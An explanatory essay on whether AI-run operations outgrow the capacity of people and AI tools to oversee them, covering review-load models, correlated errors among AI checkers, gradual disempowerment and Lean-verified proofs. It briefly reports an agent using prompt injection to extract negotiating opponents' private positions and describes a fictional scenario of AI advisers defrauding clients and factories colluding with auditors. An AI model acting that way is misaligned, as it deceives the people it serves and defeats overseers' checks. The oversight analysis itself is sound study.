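# Whether the complexity of AI-run operations outgrows AI-assisted comprehension

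## What it would mean for operations to outgrow comprehension

Companies and governments increasingly let AI systems make decisions that employees used to make, such as which supplier to pay, which claim to accept or which line of code to change. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, accounts or other software. An AI-run operation is an economic or administrative activity in which AI systems make most of the individual decisions and take most of the actions. Auditors, regulators and managers also use AI to read, summarise and check what these operations produce. So AI both adds to the work of oversight and makes that work easier, and nobody yet knows which effect will grow faster, or where.

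Companies can already let AI agents make some purchases without a person approving each one. In November 2026, Amazon added a set of agents to AWS Marketplace, its online shop for business software. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reports that a company can give an agent a budget, specify which purchases need a person's approval, and let the agent complete the rest alone. An agent building a website might choose an outside sign-in service and pay for a month of it before the manager who wanted the website has heard of the vendor. A deal that software systems conclude without a person's approval is called a machine-to-machine transaction. AI is also taking on supplier contracts. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to reach binding deals at a volume that no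 human team could manage.

Checking one vendor's security can mean reviewing 50 to 60 requirements. Adam Markowitz, who runs Drata, a compliance-software company that sells an agent for this work, told Shao that the agent cuts weeks of emails and questionnaires to minutes. He said that for each requirement it quotes the exact passage in the vendor's documents so that a person can check the conclusion. *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026) reported that the accounting firm had run an AI-driven audit of a mid-sized London-listed company alongside a conventional one. More than a hundred agents collected data, analysed it and drafted conclusions, according to Monitor's *KPMG preizkusil AI agente* (2026). KPMG said the agents dug deeper than its accountants on some issues, according to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot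 audit of effectiveness* (2026). In one area a person had to step in because an agent could not correctly compare the regulations with the company's documents, and the official opinion still rested on the conventional audit.

A firm's AI agents might make 5,000 purchases a day, and its auditor might have a hundred AI agents of its own. That auditor could understand the firm better or worse than an auditor did when fifty clerks placed the orders. The answer depends on what "understand" means and on several quantities that people tend to confuse.

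### Volume, complexity, opacity and comprehension

Volume is the number of actions, decisions or documents produced in a period. Complexity is the number of parts and interactions that an observer must consider to predict or explain what a system does. A bank that sends a billion identical payments on a fixed date has enormous volume and almost no complexity, since one rule and one list of recipients explain every payment. But even a careful reader can fail to understand a single contract if the sum it pays depends on the price of a second contract, the solvency of a third party and a definition taken from a foreign statute.

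Interactions add complexity that no single document contains. PYMNTS described a research tournament of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which one agent used prompt injection (text that another AI system mistakes for an instruction) to trick its opponents into revealing their private positions. An auditor who wanted to explain the price in such a deal would need the messages as well as the contract.

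Opacity is how hard it is for a given overseer, with given tools, to find out what a system did and why. Complexity is one cause, but secrecy and missing records are others, and they call for different remedies. A supplier's one-line pricing formula may be opaque to every customer because it is secret. If a firm deletes its agents' logs after thirty days, even a trivial purchase becomes opaque to an auditor who arrives in the third month, and a better model will not recover the logs.

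Comprehension is an overseer's ability to explain what happened, predict what will happen next and tell what an intervention would change. An auditor might be able to explain every purchase a firm's AI agents made in the past year but have no idea what the agents would do if the firm halved their budget. Counts of activity reveal very little about these abilities. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites the payments company Stripe, where coding agents reportedly produce more than 1,300 proposed changes to live software each week, with people still approving them. This figure doesn't show how closely those people examine the changes, how many defects they miss or whether their review ever changes a decision.

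### Checking an output and understanding a system

Verifying an output means establishing that it meets a stated standard, which does not require knowing how it was produced. A clerk can confirm that an invoice matches an order without knowing why the agent chose that supplier. Verifying each output can therefore miss a problem that builds up across many of them, as when 5,000 invoices all pass the check while the agents gradually make the firm dependent on a single vendor.

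Verification is also easier than doing the work only for some tasks. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), an analysis of generative AI in university mathematics, argues that overseeing takes less effort than producing where a bounded check exists. Unfamiliar problems and research-level arguments have no such check, so the verifier must be nearly as competent as someone who could have done the work. Those are also the tasks for which people most want AI. Applied to purchasing, the argument suggests that it will stay easy to check whether an organization paid the agreed price, but not whether it bought the right system.

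Whether operations have outgrown comprehension also depends on whose understanding counts. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a strict standard, under which the people responsible for a piece of AI research must explain it to an independent auditor without AI help, as in a thesis defence. Contributors must thoroughly understand the design, the behaviour of the implementation and the process, and have good familiarity with the findings. They need not explain the internals of a neural network beyond what the industry knows.

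A looser standard is AI-assisted comprehension, in which people understand the activity with the help of AI tools that search, summarise, test or explain it. This is the realistic standard for most institutions, since an auditor working unaided already cannot keep up with 5,000 purchases a day. But it requires a way to tell whether a person understands the activity or is only repeating the tool's output. One reasonable test is whether the person can notice when the tool is wrong.

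### A comparison of two growth rates

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) compares the rate at which a system generates decisions that need approval (*G*) with the rate at which a human can meaningfully verify them (*H*). While *G* is no greater than *H*, reviewers can engage with each decision. As *G* passes *H*, they have less time for each one. Once *G* is far larger than *H*, approval becomes a formality and reviewers rely on proxy signals.

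This treats *H* as a fixed human limit, but AI tools might change that limit. Supervisory load is the number of items that need review multiplied by the effort each one takes. Review capacity is the amount of checking, at a required depth, that an institution can do in a given period with the tools it has. Suppose the firm's rules send one purchase in a hundred to a person, which comes to 50 a day, and each takes 15 minutes to review. The load is then 12.5 hours a day. If volume grows tenfold, the load rises to 125 hours. If an AI tool also cuts each review to one minute, the load falls to about eight hours, less than at the start. (The tool's effect can be counted as lower effort or as higher capacity, but not both.) Operations outgrow comprehension when load keeps growing faster than capacity.

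The answer can depend on the overseer, the domain and the depth of understanding required. The firm's controller has all the logs, while a tax authority may see one return a year. A competition regulator who suspects that the agents of rival firms are settling on common prices needs data from all of them. The one-minute review in the example may be enough to check a price but useless for explaining why the agents prefer a supplier. An overseer who is far behind may also be catching up, and one who is comfortably ahead may be losing ground, so measuring the gap once is not enough to tell whether it is growing.

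People already use AI both to write scientific papers and to review them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. It also reports that about one in twenty papers accepted at two other computer-science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented. False references are among the easiest errors to check for, so these cases suggest that reviewers, with or without AI, were not doing even the bounded checks, and that an easy check will not necessarily be done.

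### The pessimistic case

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over economies and states without any AI system seizing power. Competition drives the process, because a firm that keeps strict human oversight spends more time and money than a firm that delegates to AI, and loses business to it. Human experts take years to train, while a developer can copy an AI system for the cost of computing. As AI replaces human labour, close oversight may stop working because the work is too fast, large and complex for people to follow.

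They expect something similar in government. Citizens can question a human official, but an AI decision process may be too complex for people to review meaningfully, and any review may itself depend on more AI. In their most extreme scenario, AI systems draft and interpret laws that citizens cannot navigate without AI assistance, and the economy becomes too complex for people to regulate it or make informed choices within it.

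The competitive mechanism looks sound and is already visible. The head of AWS Marketplace justified letting agents buy independently by telling Shao that speed is the most important thing in the current climate. The claim that delegation leads to incomprehension is weaker. Kulveit and colleagues hedge it with "may" and "might", and they do not compare the growth of AI labour with the growth of anyone's capacity to review it. Needing AI to review AI is also less obviously a defeat than they imply. As they observe, people already need lawyers to deal with the law, but clients keep some control because they can hire a second lawyer, complain or sue. The main question seems to be whether users of AI reviewers will have equally independent recourse.

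Since 2021, AI safety researchers have discussed a scenario in which people gradually lose their understanding of AI-run operations. At first, AI systems design factories and pick investments in ways that people can follow. Later, reviewers lose track of what the robots in a factory are doing, so they cannot judge a design's trade-offs between cost, quality and robustness. Investment cases come to depend on forecasts about an economy that few people still understand. People therefore judge by results, such as whether the product sells and the account grows. Sometimes good results are faked, as when an AI adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme or a factory colludes with the auditors who value its output. People respond with more sensors, audits of the auditors and penalties for figures that later prove wrong. These fixes work, but each one adds systems that people do not understand. Eventually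 an inspector can find out what a factory makes only by asking another AI system, and can no longer tell real alarms from false ones.

This is fiction, and its author expected things to turn out better. It assumes that the change takes only a few years; a slower one would leave more time to improve oversight tools. It is useful because it shows how verification by results could keep working long after comprehension is lost, and then fail when machines also produce the measurements.

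### The optimistic case

A model that can write ten thousand contracts can also read them. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, describes managing complexity as a speciality of AI, which takes in large amounts of information, finds patterns and picks out what matters. AI already helps people understand large codebases and network traffic. Lohn suggests that it might also review every software component or transaction across an organisation's supply chain, a job too complex for people to do adequately. An auditor who used to sample fifty invoices could then have AI read every invoice.

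Oversight need not be slower than the operation either, because a reviewing agent built on the same model as the purchasing agent can run as fast and examine a payment before the money leaves. Overseers can also limit what agents buy by setting budgets, approved categories and thresholds. Bill Fitzgerald, an executive at the compliance company Vanta, told Shao that he expects agents to make many small purchases with full autonomy, while deals of seven figures and up will always involve a person. Such rules reduce the number of items that need review, but they do not address harm that accumulates from small items.

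The main objection is that the AI checking the work may share a model with the AI that did it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that when AI checks AI, a cheap checker raises the share of work that counts as verified. If both systems have the same blind spots, errors pass both, and true quality can fall while the measured share holds steady. How often this happens is an empirical question. KPMG's trial had an unusual safeguard because a conventional audit of the same company ran alongside it, so the firm could compare the agents' work with that audit. An auditor who relies on agents alone has no such comparison. Jim Logothetis, the head of the US audit regulator, takes the middle position that AI will make accounting stronger but can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

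Two parties can also have the same model without having the same data or authority. Lohn expects high-level decisions in cyber operations to stay slower than the technology allows, because stakeholders have differing and often unstated preferences that someone must seek out. Even when automated review flags a problem in a second, a committee can take a week to decide what to do about it.

### Computer networks as a case where both arguments hold

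Lohn applies both arguments to cyberspace, which no person has ever understood completely. People manage through layers of abstraction: circuits, the low-level software that controls them, applications, and the protocols that connect machines. A specialist knows a few of these in detail. AI helps explain the pieces, but it may also write vast amounts of new code, some of it hard for humans to read, and contribute to the standards and protocols that everything else runs on. Lohn concludes that even AI beyond today's presumed limits may not make the whole much easier to comprehend. People will still understand cyberspace in the abstract and in its individual parts, which is enough for many purposes.

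Lohn calls these assessments preliminary, and they are judgements not supported by measurements. But if nobody could understand the whole even before AI, the question becomes whether the abstractions stay good enough to act on.

Events in November 2026 offer a partial test. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 software flaws that month, nearly twenty times as many as a year earlier, because AI has made flaws quick and cheap to find. Airlines, banks and workplaces then suffered outages. Security experts and US officials thought hurried fixes were a likely factor, although the causes remained unclear and the director of national intelligence saw no indication that the outages were related. Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) also reports that IT teams were scrambling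 to repair flaws AI had uncovered, and that some repairs caused failures. If this diagnosis is right, AI has improved the ability to find faults more quickly than it has improved the ability to tell what a repair will change. Overseers need that second ability, which is part of comprehension, to intervene safely.

The same episode shows how much the workload depends on sorting the flaws. Of about 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363. A tool that could pick those out in advance would cut the workload by more than 98%, but people learned which ones they were only after the attacks.

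### What could settle it

Neither camp has measured how fast operations are growing more complex or how fast AI-assisted comprehension is improving, and each available kind of evidence addresses only part of the question. Formal models can show which assumptions make complexity outgrow comprehension, but the measurements must come from other sources. The 2008 financial crisis is a completed case of financial products outgrowing their supervisors' understanding, though those supervisors had no modern AI. Market crashes that lasted minutes left detailed records, so the time investigators needed to explain them, and how far they agreed, is a direct measure of how well people can explain machine-speed events afterward, but it tells us less about how well they can predict them. Experiments can isolate an AI tool's contribution by varying the tool and keeping the material fixed, but only on tasks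 far smaller than understanding a bank or a ministry.

Observing working systems covers the right scale, but it is hard to choose what to measure. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, the amount AI spends unsupervised, and the complexity of legislation. These measure delegation and complexity. To measure comprehension, someone would have to test the overseers themselves, with questions like those Bodkin and colleagues would put to researchers, and repeat the test over several years as the operations grow.

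## Models of how machine output and review capacity grow

Several researchers have written equations to model whether machine output outgrows the capacity to review it. Nobody has calibrated these equations on data from a working institution. They show what would follow from particular growth rates, but the rates are still guesses.

### Compound load against linear capacity

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Hiroki Naito of the UTIE Research Institute in Japan writes supervisory load as *W* = *V* × *L*, where *V* is volume and *L* is the reviewer time each item takes. Reviewers can examine everything properly only if *W* does not exceed their capacity, *C*. If an office has 100 reviewer hours a week and receives 80 filings a week that each need two hours, its load is 160 hours, so it must skip 30 filings or shorten its reviews.

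The office may not see the damage in its statistics, because it counts only the errors its reviewers catch. Suppose 10,000 filings contain 500 errors and reviewers catch 80% of them, missing 100. Volume then doubles, and the hurried reviewers catch only half of the 1,000 errors. The number caught rises from 400 to 500, while the number missed rises from 100 to 500.

Naito limits the model to fields where mistakes do serious harm, no mechanical check exists, a person or organisation answers for errors, and anyone may submit. Patent offices, courts and scientific journals meet these conditions. A hospital whose fixed staff use AI for diagnosis doesn't meet them, because it controls its own caseload. Purchasing agents fit only partly, because the firm that runs them decides how many to run, but the tax authority and the competition regulator have to handle whatever volume comes.

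The review load is the number of items multiplied by the effort needed to review each one. If the number of items grows 20% a year and the effort per item grows 25%, the load grows 50% a year, because 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. The growth in the number of items is better documented. Naito cites surges in patent applications and preprints but has no direct evidence that the effort per item is rising.

Suppose an institution starts with a load of 50 hours and a capacity of 100. Load grows 30% a year, and hiring adds 20 hours of capacity every year. In the first year load rises by only 15 hours, so capacity pulls further ahead. In the fifth year load rises by 43 hours while hiring still adds 20, and load overtakes capacity after about five and a half years. If the institution hires twice as fast, this takes a little over eight years. No fixed yearly addition is enough, because the yearly increase in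 load eventually exceeds it and keeps growing until load overtakes capacity.

The same arithmetic shows that a single large improvement delays overload only a little. At 30% growth, doubling an otherwise fixed capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years, the time the load takes to double. Permanently eliminating 95% of the load postpones it by 11.4 years. Slowing the growth helps more, since cutting it from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time left.

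### Capacity that also compounds

Linear growth is a fair assumption for an office that hires and trains people. It is doubtful for one whose reviewers use software that improves every year. Naito covers that case with a formula for the time until overload:

t* = ln(s) / [ln(1+g) − ln(1+h)]

Here s is the initial slack (capacity divided by load), g is the yearly growth of load and h the yearly growth of capacity. The top line measures how much ground load has to make up, and the bottom line how fast it does so. With capacity at twice the load and load growing 50% a year, the results are:

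| Yearly growth of capacity | Time until load exceeds capacity |
|---|---|
| 20% | about 3.1 years |
| 40% | about 10 years |
| 45% | about 20 years |
| 50% or more | never |

Near the break-even point, the predicted date of overload is very sensitive to the growth rates. A forecaster who put capacity growth at 45% when it was 40% would get that date wrong by a decade. Initial spare capacity matters less. An institution that began with four times the capacity it needed, and expanded that capacity by 20% a year, would still be overloaded in just over six years.

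Much of the dispute between optimists and pessimists is therefore about whether AI gives overseers a one-off gain or a growing one. The tool in the earlier purchasing example cut a review from 15 minutes to one. Without further improvement, a load growing 50% a year would use up that gain in less than seven years. But if successive tools doubled what a reviewer could handle every two years, capacity would grow by about 41% a year, faster than a load growing at 30% but slower than one growing at 50%.

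Naito treats AI assistance as a one-off gain because it multiplies a reviewer's throughput by some bounded factor. Naito argues that if AI did the checking itself, someone would then have to check the AI. Because a person is accountable for the result, this chain of checks always ends with a human who has limited hours.

This regress looks weaker than Naito suggests, because a person can check an AI checker by sampling. The sample size needed to estimate an error rate hardly depends on the number of decisions. About 750 random purchases are enough to estimate an error rate of around 2% to within a percentage point, whether the agents made 50,000 purchases or 50 million. But sampling shows how often the checker fails without identifying all the purchases it got wrong, so it is a poor substitute for full review where a single miss would be disastrous or the law requires a person to examine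 every case.

It is not yet known whether AI gets better at checking as fast as it gets better at producing. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews the research on language models. Dedicated verifiers improve results in mathematics and code, but one evaluation found that a model was no better at verifying answers to a set of factual questions than at generating them, and another found tasks on which models generated better than they verified. One theory holds that generation and verification abilities converge as a model improves by training on its own judgements. If so, an overseer who uses the same model as the operator should expect the advantage of checking over doing to shrink. The overseer could still gain an advantage from better data, more computing time or a mechanical test that the operator's agents have to pass.

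### Effort that rises with interactions

Effort per item can grow because the items affect one another. Naito gives the example of a patent examiner who compares every claim in an application with every earlier document it cites. Twenty claims and thirty documents require 600 comparisons. Doubling both makes the file about twice as long but quadruples the comparisons. Naito offers this as a hypothesis and proposes testing it against recorded review times, since most comparisons may take an examiner no time.

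The same multiplication applies to populations of AI agents. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs and 10,000 form about 50 million. If an overseer had to examine every pair and the number of agents grew by only 22.5% a year, the work would grow by about 50% a year.

But most possible pairs of agents never deal with each other. If each agent trades with twenty others regardless of the population's size, 10,000 agents have 100,000 trading links, and the number of links grows in proportion to the number of agents. Many questions do not involve pairs. For example, a controller can find out what the agents spent last month, or what share went to one vendor, by adding up the payments.

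Pairs matter when the outcome depends on who dealt with whom. Companies can pass money in a circle to inflate their sales. Agents that set prices for rival sellers can settle into keeping prices high. An error in one agent's output can spread when other agents use it as input. Random sampling is likely to miss such patterns when they are rare. If five agents out of 10,000 collude, they form ten of the 50 million pairs, and a random sample of 10,000 pairs has about a 0.2% chance of including any of them. An investigator would do better to compare every seller's prices with its costs and examine the outliers. That takes far less work than examining pairs, but it finds only the kinds of collusion the investigator thought to look for.

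### Limiting the flow

Naito concludes that institutions should limit how much reaches their reviewers, but should not screen it by content. An AI screener might judge wrongly, and a human one would use up the hours that the limit is meant to protect. Under Naito's proposal, an office instead counts a filing's claims, pages and references, divides each count by the median for past filings, and multiplies the ratios that exceed one. A filing at twice the median on all three scores eight. The office also fixes the total hours its reviewers work in each period.

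Filings that score high or exceed the submitter's quota take a slower route that places a burden on the submitter. Naito derives four requirements for this route. It must involve no judgement of content, take no reviewer time, take up an identified person's time (a fee would let the rich submit without limit), and impose that burden separately for each filing. Waiting in an office for, for example, two hours multiplied by the excess score would meet all four. Naito uses the waiting room only to show that the requirements are compatible and does not recommend it, because it would be hard on disabled people and applicants who live far away.

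A cap on hours protects the depth of review but does not reduce demand. If demand grows 50% a year and capacity stays flat, the share of filings that the office can review falls by a third every year. The cap turns the shortage into a visible queue, which people can argue about, whereas without it reviews would become less careful without anyone seeing it.

Naito also ran a simulation with 100,000 combinations of assumed growth rates. With hiring and better tools alone, load exceeded capacity in year 5 in the median case, and adding the quota and the score delayed this to year 8. The advantage disappeared in most runs if submitters learned to evade the score within about six years, and Naito thinks they might need only one or two. Naito assumes that capacity grows linearly under every policy, so the simulation doesn't test the case that optimists care about, in which AI makes capacity compound.

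A company could quite easily apply the same idea to its own agents by limiting their daily purchases to the number its auditors can check. Competition discourages companies from adopting such a cap voluntarily, as it does with other strict oversight, but a public authority could impose the cap on everyone.

### The cost of automating and the cost of verifying

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, compares machine output and review capacity in terms of money. A firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a worker's wage. It can afford to verify the result when checking costs less than the most it would pay for assurance. The cost to automate is the difficulty of the task divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it falls as either grows. The cost to verify is an expert's wage multiplied by the time the outcome takes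 to become known, divided by the expert's experience.

The delay before an outcome is known ranges from milliseconds, when a compiler reports a programming error, to years, when a venture investment goes bad. Experience shortens the wait, because a seasoned investor can often see where a deal is heading, but experienced people cost more. If an expert with twice the experience reaches a judgement in half the time but earns three times as much, the check becomes 50% more expensive.

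Catalini and colleagues define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that agents can do affordably minus the share that people can verify affordably. They expect the gap to widen because computing power keeps growing while junior staff lose the routine work that would have made them experts. Experts who correct AI systems also produce training data that helps automate their own work.

The gap can understate the danger. Suppose agents can affordably do 60% of tasks and people can affordably verify 60%, but only 40% of tasks are in both groups. The gap is then zero, yet a fifth of all tasks are ones that firms can afford to automate but not to verify. The paper's other measure, the "verifiable share", avoids this problem because it counts only the tasks in both groups.

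The prediction that the gap will widen depends heavily on including computing power in the formula for automation but not in the formula for verification. That choice needs defending, because verification involves several kinds of work. AI already speeds up some of this work, such as reading and comparing documents. Neither people nor AI can shorten the wait for a ten-year loan to mature, although good early-warning data can reveal trouble before a default. The law makes people responsible for the result.

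The premise that verification will keep depending on human time holds best where outcomes take years to appear and someone has to be accountable for them. It fails where a mechanical check exists, as Catalini and colleagues accept for mathematical proofs and protein structures. They also expect tamper-evident logs and better monitoring to make more tasks practical to check.

They then consider letting AI do the verifying. The cost of a check becomes the lower of the human cost and an amount that falls as computing power grows, so more tasks are affordable to check. As the previous section mentioned, they object that a checker with the same blind spots as the agent will pass its errors.

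In the paper's model, the agents' work drifts away from what people want at a speed that depends on the size of the gap, and human effort pulls it back. AI checking narrows the gap, but correlated errors from shared blind spots multiply the drift. For a given amount of human effort, the checking does net harm only if this multiplier exceeds the factor by which the gap shrinks. If checking cut the gap to a quarter of its size, for example, the multiplier would have to be more than four. The paper assumes it is far above one but doesn't estimate it, and leaves the full formal treatment to a later version.

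### Shared blind spots as a discount on capacity

Other researchers have measured how strongly AI checkers' errors are correlated. They often express the result as a number of effective votes. If a panel of *n* checkers has an average error correlation of ρ, it provides about as much independent information as *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] checkers with uncorrelated errors. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many similar checkers the panel has.

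In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth only 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could raise that to at most about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong in about one case in eleven.

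These figures probably overstate the problem for auditing. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagreed. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be cases where they read an ambiguous sentence the same way. Whether an invoice matches its order is less open to interpretation.

A panel can also be useful even with few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling for online shops, combined 21 judge configurations that were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family added more to the panel than a new prompt did.

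Stronger models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right in 91–93% of cases on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as those from the same company. A frontier model and a much weaker open model had almost unrelated errors, with a correlation of 0.07.

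These averages allow a rough estimate of how many errors a second checker would catch. Suppose a frontier model makes 1,000 such decisions and gets 80 wrong. A second frontier model would catch about 74 of those errors if its own were independent, but only about 32 with a correlation of 0.56. An open model that is right only 66% of the time would catch about 44, because it fails on different cases. It would also flag some 300 correct decisions, so this diversity catches more errors but leaves people with much more to review. Hossain and colleagues also found that a mixed panel of eleven models had far more effective votes than the three frontier models, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate, at 91.5% against 93.3%.

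Comprehension also includes predicting what agents will do next, and the evidence on this is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three older models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters. Part of this correlation probably comes from surprising events, which make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, rather than from a shared blind spot. The human figures also come from other research, so they may not be directly comparable.

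Whether the correlation is rising matters most for how long capacity keeps up with load. A constant discount reduces only the overseer's starting slack, while a discount that gets worse every year reduces the rate at which effective capacity grows. In the earlier example, capacity that grew 40% a year kept up with load for ten years. If the effective share of that capacity also shrank by 10% a year, effective capacity would grow 26% a year and overload would come after only four years.

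*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities improved, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher error correlations among more accurate models. This is some evidence that overlapping errors weaken AI review more as models improve. But more accurate models also make fewer mistakes. If two models' error rates each fall from 16% to 8% while the correlation of their errors rises from 0.40 to 0.56, the share of cases that both get wrong still falls from about 8% to 5%. If the models also handled twice as many decisions, however, the number of cases that both get wrong would rise.

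### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Writers on AI oversight often appeal to an older, more general argument, the law of requisite variety from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956), where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. Ashby describes a game played on a table of outcomes. An opponent picks a row, then a regulator who has seen that choice picks a column, aiming for the same outcome every time.

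Suppose the table has twelve rows for the possible disturbances and three columns for the possible responses, and no outcome appears twice in the same column. The regulator can keep the outcome constant for three of the rows by using a different column for each. For a fourth row it must reuse a column, which produces a new outcome. Even if the regulator always chooses the best response, the twelve disturbances lead to at least four different outcomes. Only a greater variety of responses can reduce that minimum. The law follows from how a table can be arranged, so no new technology can overturn it.

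*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) applies the law of requisite variety to audits. A one-time audit, if it is the only oversight, is a single response to agents that keep producing new behaviour. The paper describes this as a qualitative application, not a proof. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that oversight depends on the variety an overseer will actually use and on whether it can respond in time. For example, a supervisor that has fifty legal powers but only ever sends warning letters has very little variety.

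The law is weaker than it sounds, because in practice many disturbances lead to the same harmless outcome. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out that the popular version, in which a controller needs as much variety as its environment, is false in general. A bacterium can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet it finds food and avoids poison in a complicated world. An overseer can similarly use one spending limit to cap the loss from any single purchase, whatever mistake the agent made.

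Ashby also denied that size was the real difficulty. Large systems are often made of parts that barely affect one another, and a regulator can deal with such parts separately. A machine with 50 dials of 25 settings each has about 10^70 possible combinations. Someone can find the right setting for every dial in at most 1,250 trials if each dial controls its own part, but the search may be hopeless if every dial affects every part. For AI-run operations, the connections between agents therefore matter more than the number of agents, and overseers have a reason to keep operations independent of one another.

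A regulator can also build other regulators. In Ashby's example, twenty men cannot keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity by adjusting the controls themselves, but they may manage it by maintaining air conditioners. The machines take their information directly from the rooms, so the men don't have to process it. *The CASE Framework* (2026) recommends the same division of labour for companies, with machines absorbing the variety while people set boundaries and answer for the consequences.

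The twenty men control the rooms without knowing what happens in any of them, and this kind of control can make comprehension harder. Ashby noted that someone in a perfectly air-conditioned room with the blinds drawn cannot tell what the weather is like outside, because a good regulator keeps disturbances from showing in the result. Similarly, a supervisor who sees only steady outcomes from a firm's AI agents cannot tell, without their logs, whether the agents are handling routine orders or narrowly averting a failure every hour.

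## What makes a complex product cheap or expensive to check

A solved sudoku is much easier to check than to produce. The solver may have to try many combinations, but a checker only has to confirm that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once.

Checking a complex product takes little work when the producer hands over what they found, but it can be hopeless when the checker has to search for it. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with two prime numbers, 7,019 and 5,683. They multiply to 39,888,977, which anyone given all three numbers can check with one multiplication. Someone given only 39,888,977 has to look for the factors, and the simplest method means trying nearly 750 primes. If that number had a thousand digits, no ordinary computer could find its factors in any plausible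 time by known methods.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical work is the easiest to check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are too many steps for people. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A program called its kernel accepts or rejects every step, which requires no understanding of what the proof is about.

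On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the release consisted of a four-page note and source code, with no paper. The code was about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A referee reading a page a minute for eight hours a day would need about 17 months to read them.

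Lean's users certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked:

- The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
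- Several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof of their own that they cannot accept a false one.

The first and third checks matter because a computer can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, which may not be the statement people have in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but are false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also covers 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the main theorem of the paper it came with. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily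 have assumed so.

People therefore still have to read the statement, but not the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, the part that needed human judgement was a short definition, which would have been just as short if the proof had run to 170 million lines. The volume of work grew enormously, but the human effort needed to supervise it hardly changed.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter proof had passed all of his checks by the following day, the longest of which took five hours. Sernau's group also posted a "readable" edition four times as long as the compact one, so a shorter proof is evidently not always easier to follow.

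### Certainty without understanding

Mathematicians were certain of the result within about a day and had a much shorter proof within a week. Explaining the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write a guide in the style of ordinary number theory, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further hypotheses without proving any of them outright. It is a good example of AI-assisted comprehension, since two days of work produced a useful outline of a proof that would take more than a year to read. But it left thirteen gaps in the explanation, although the proof itself had none. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

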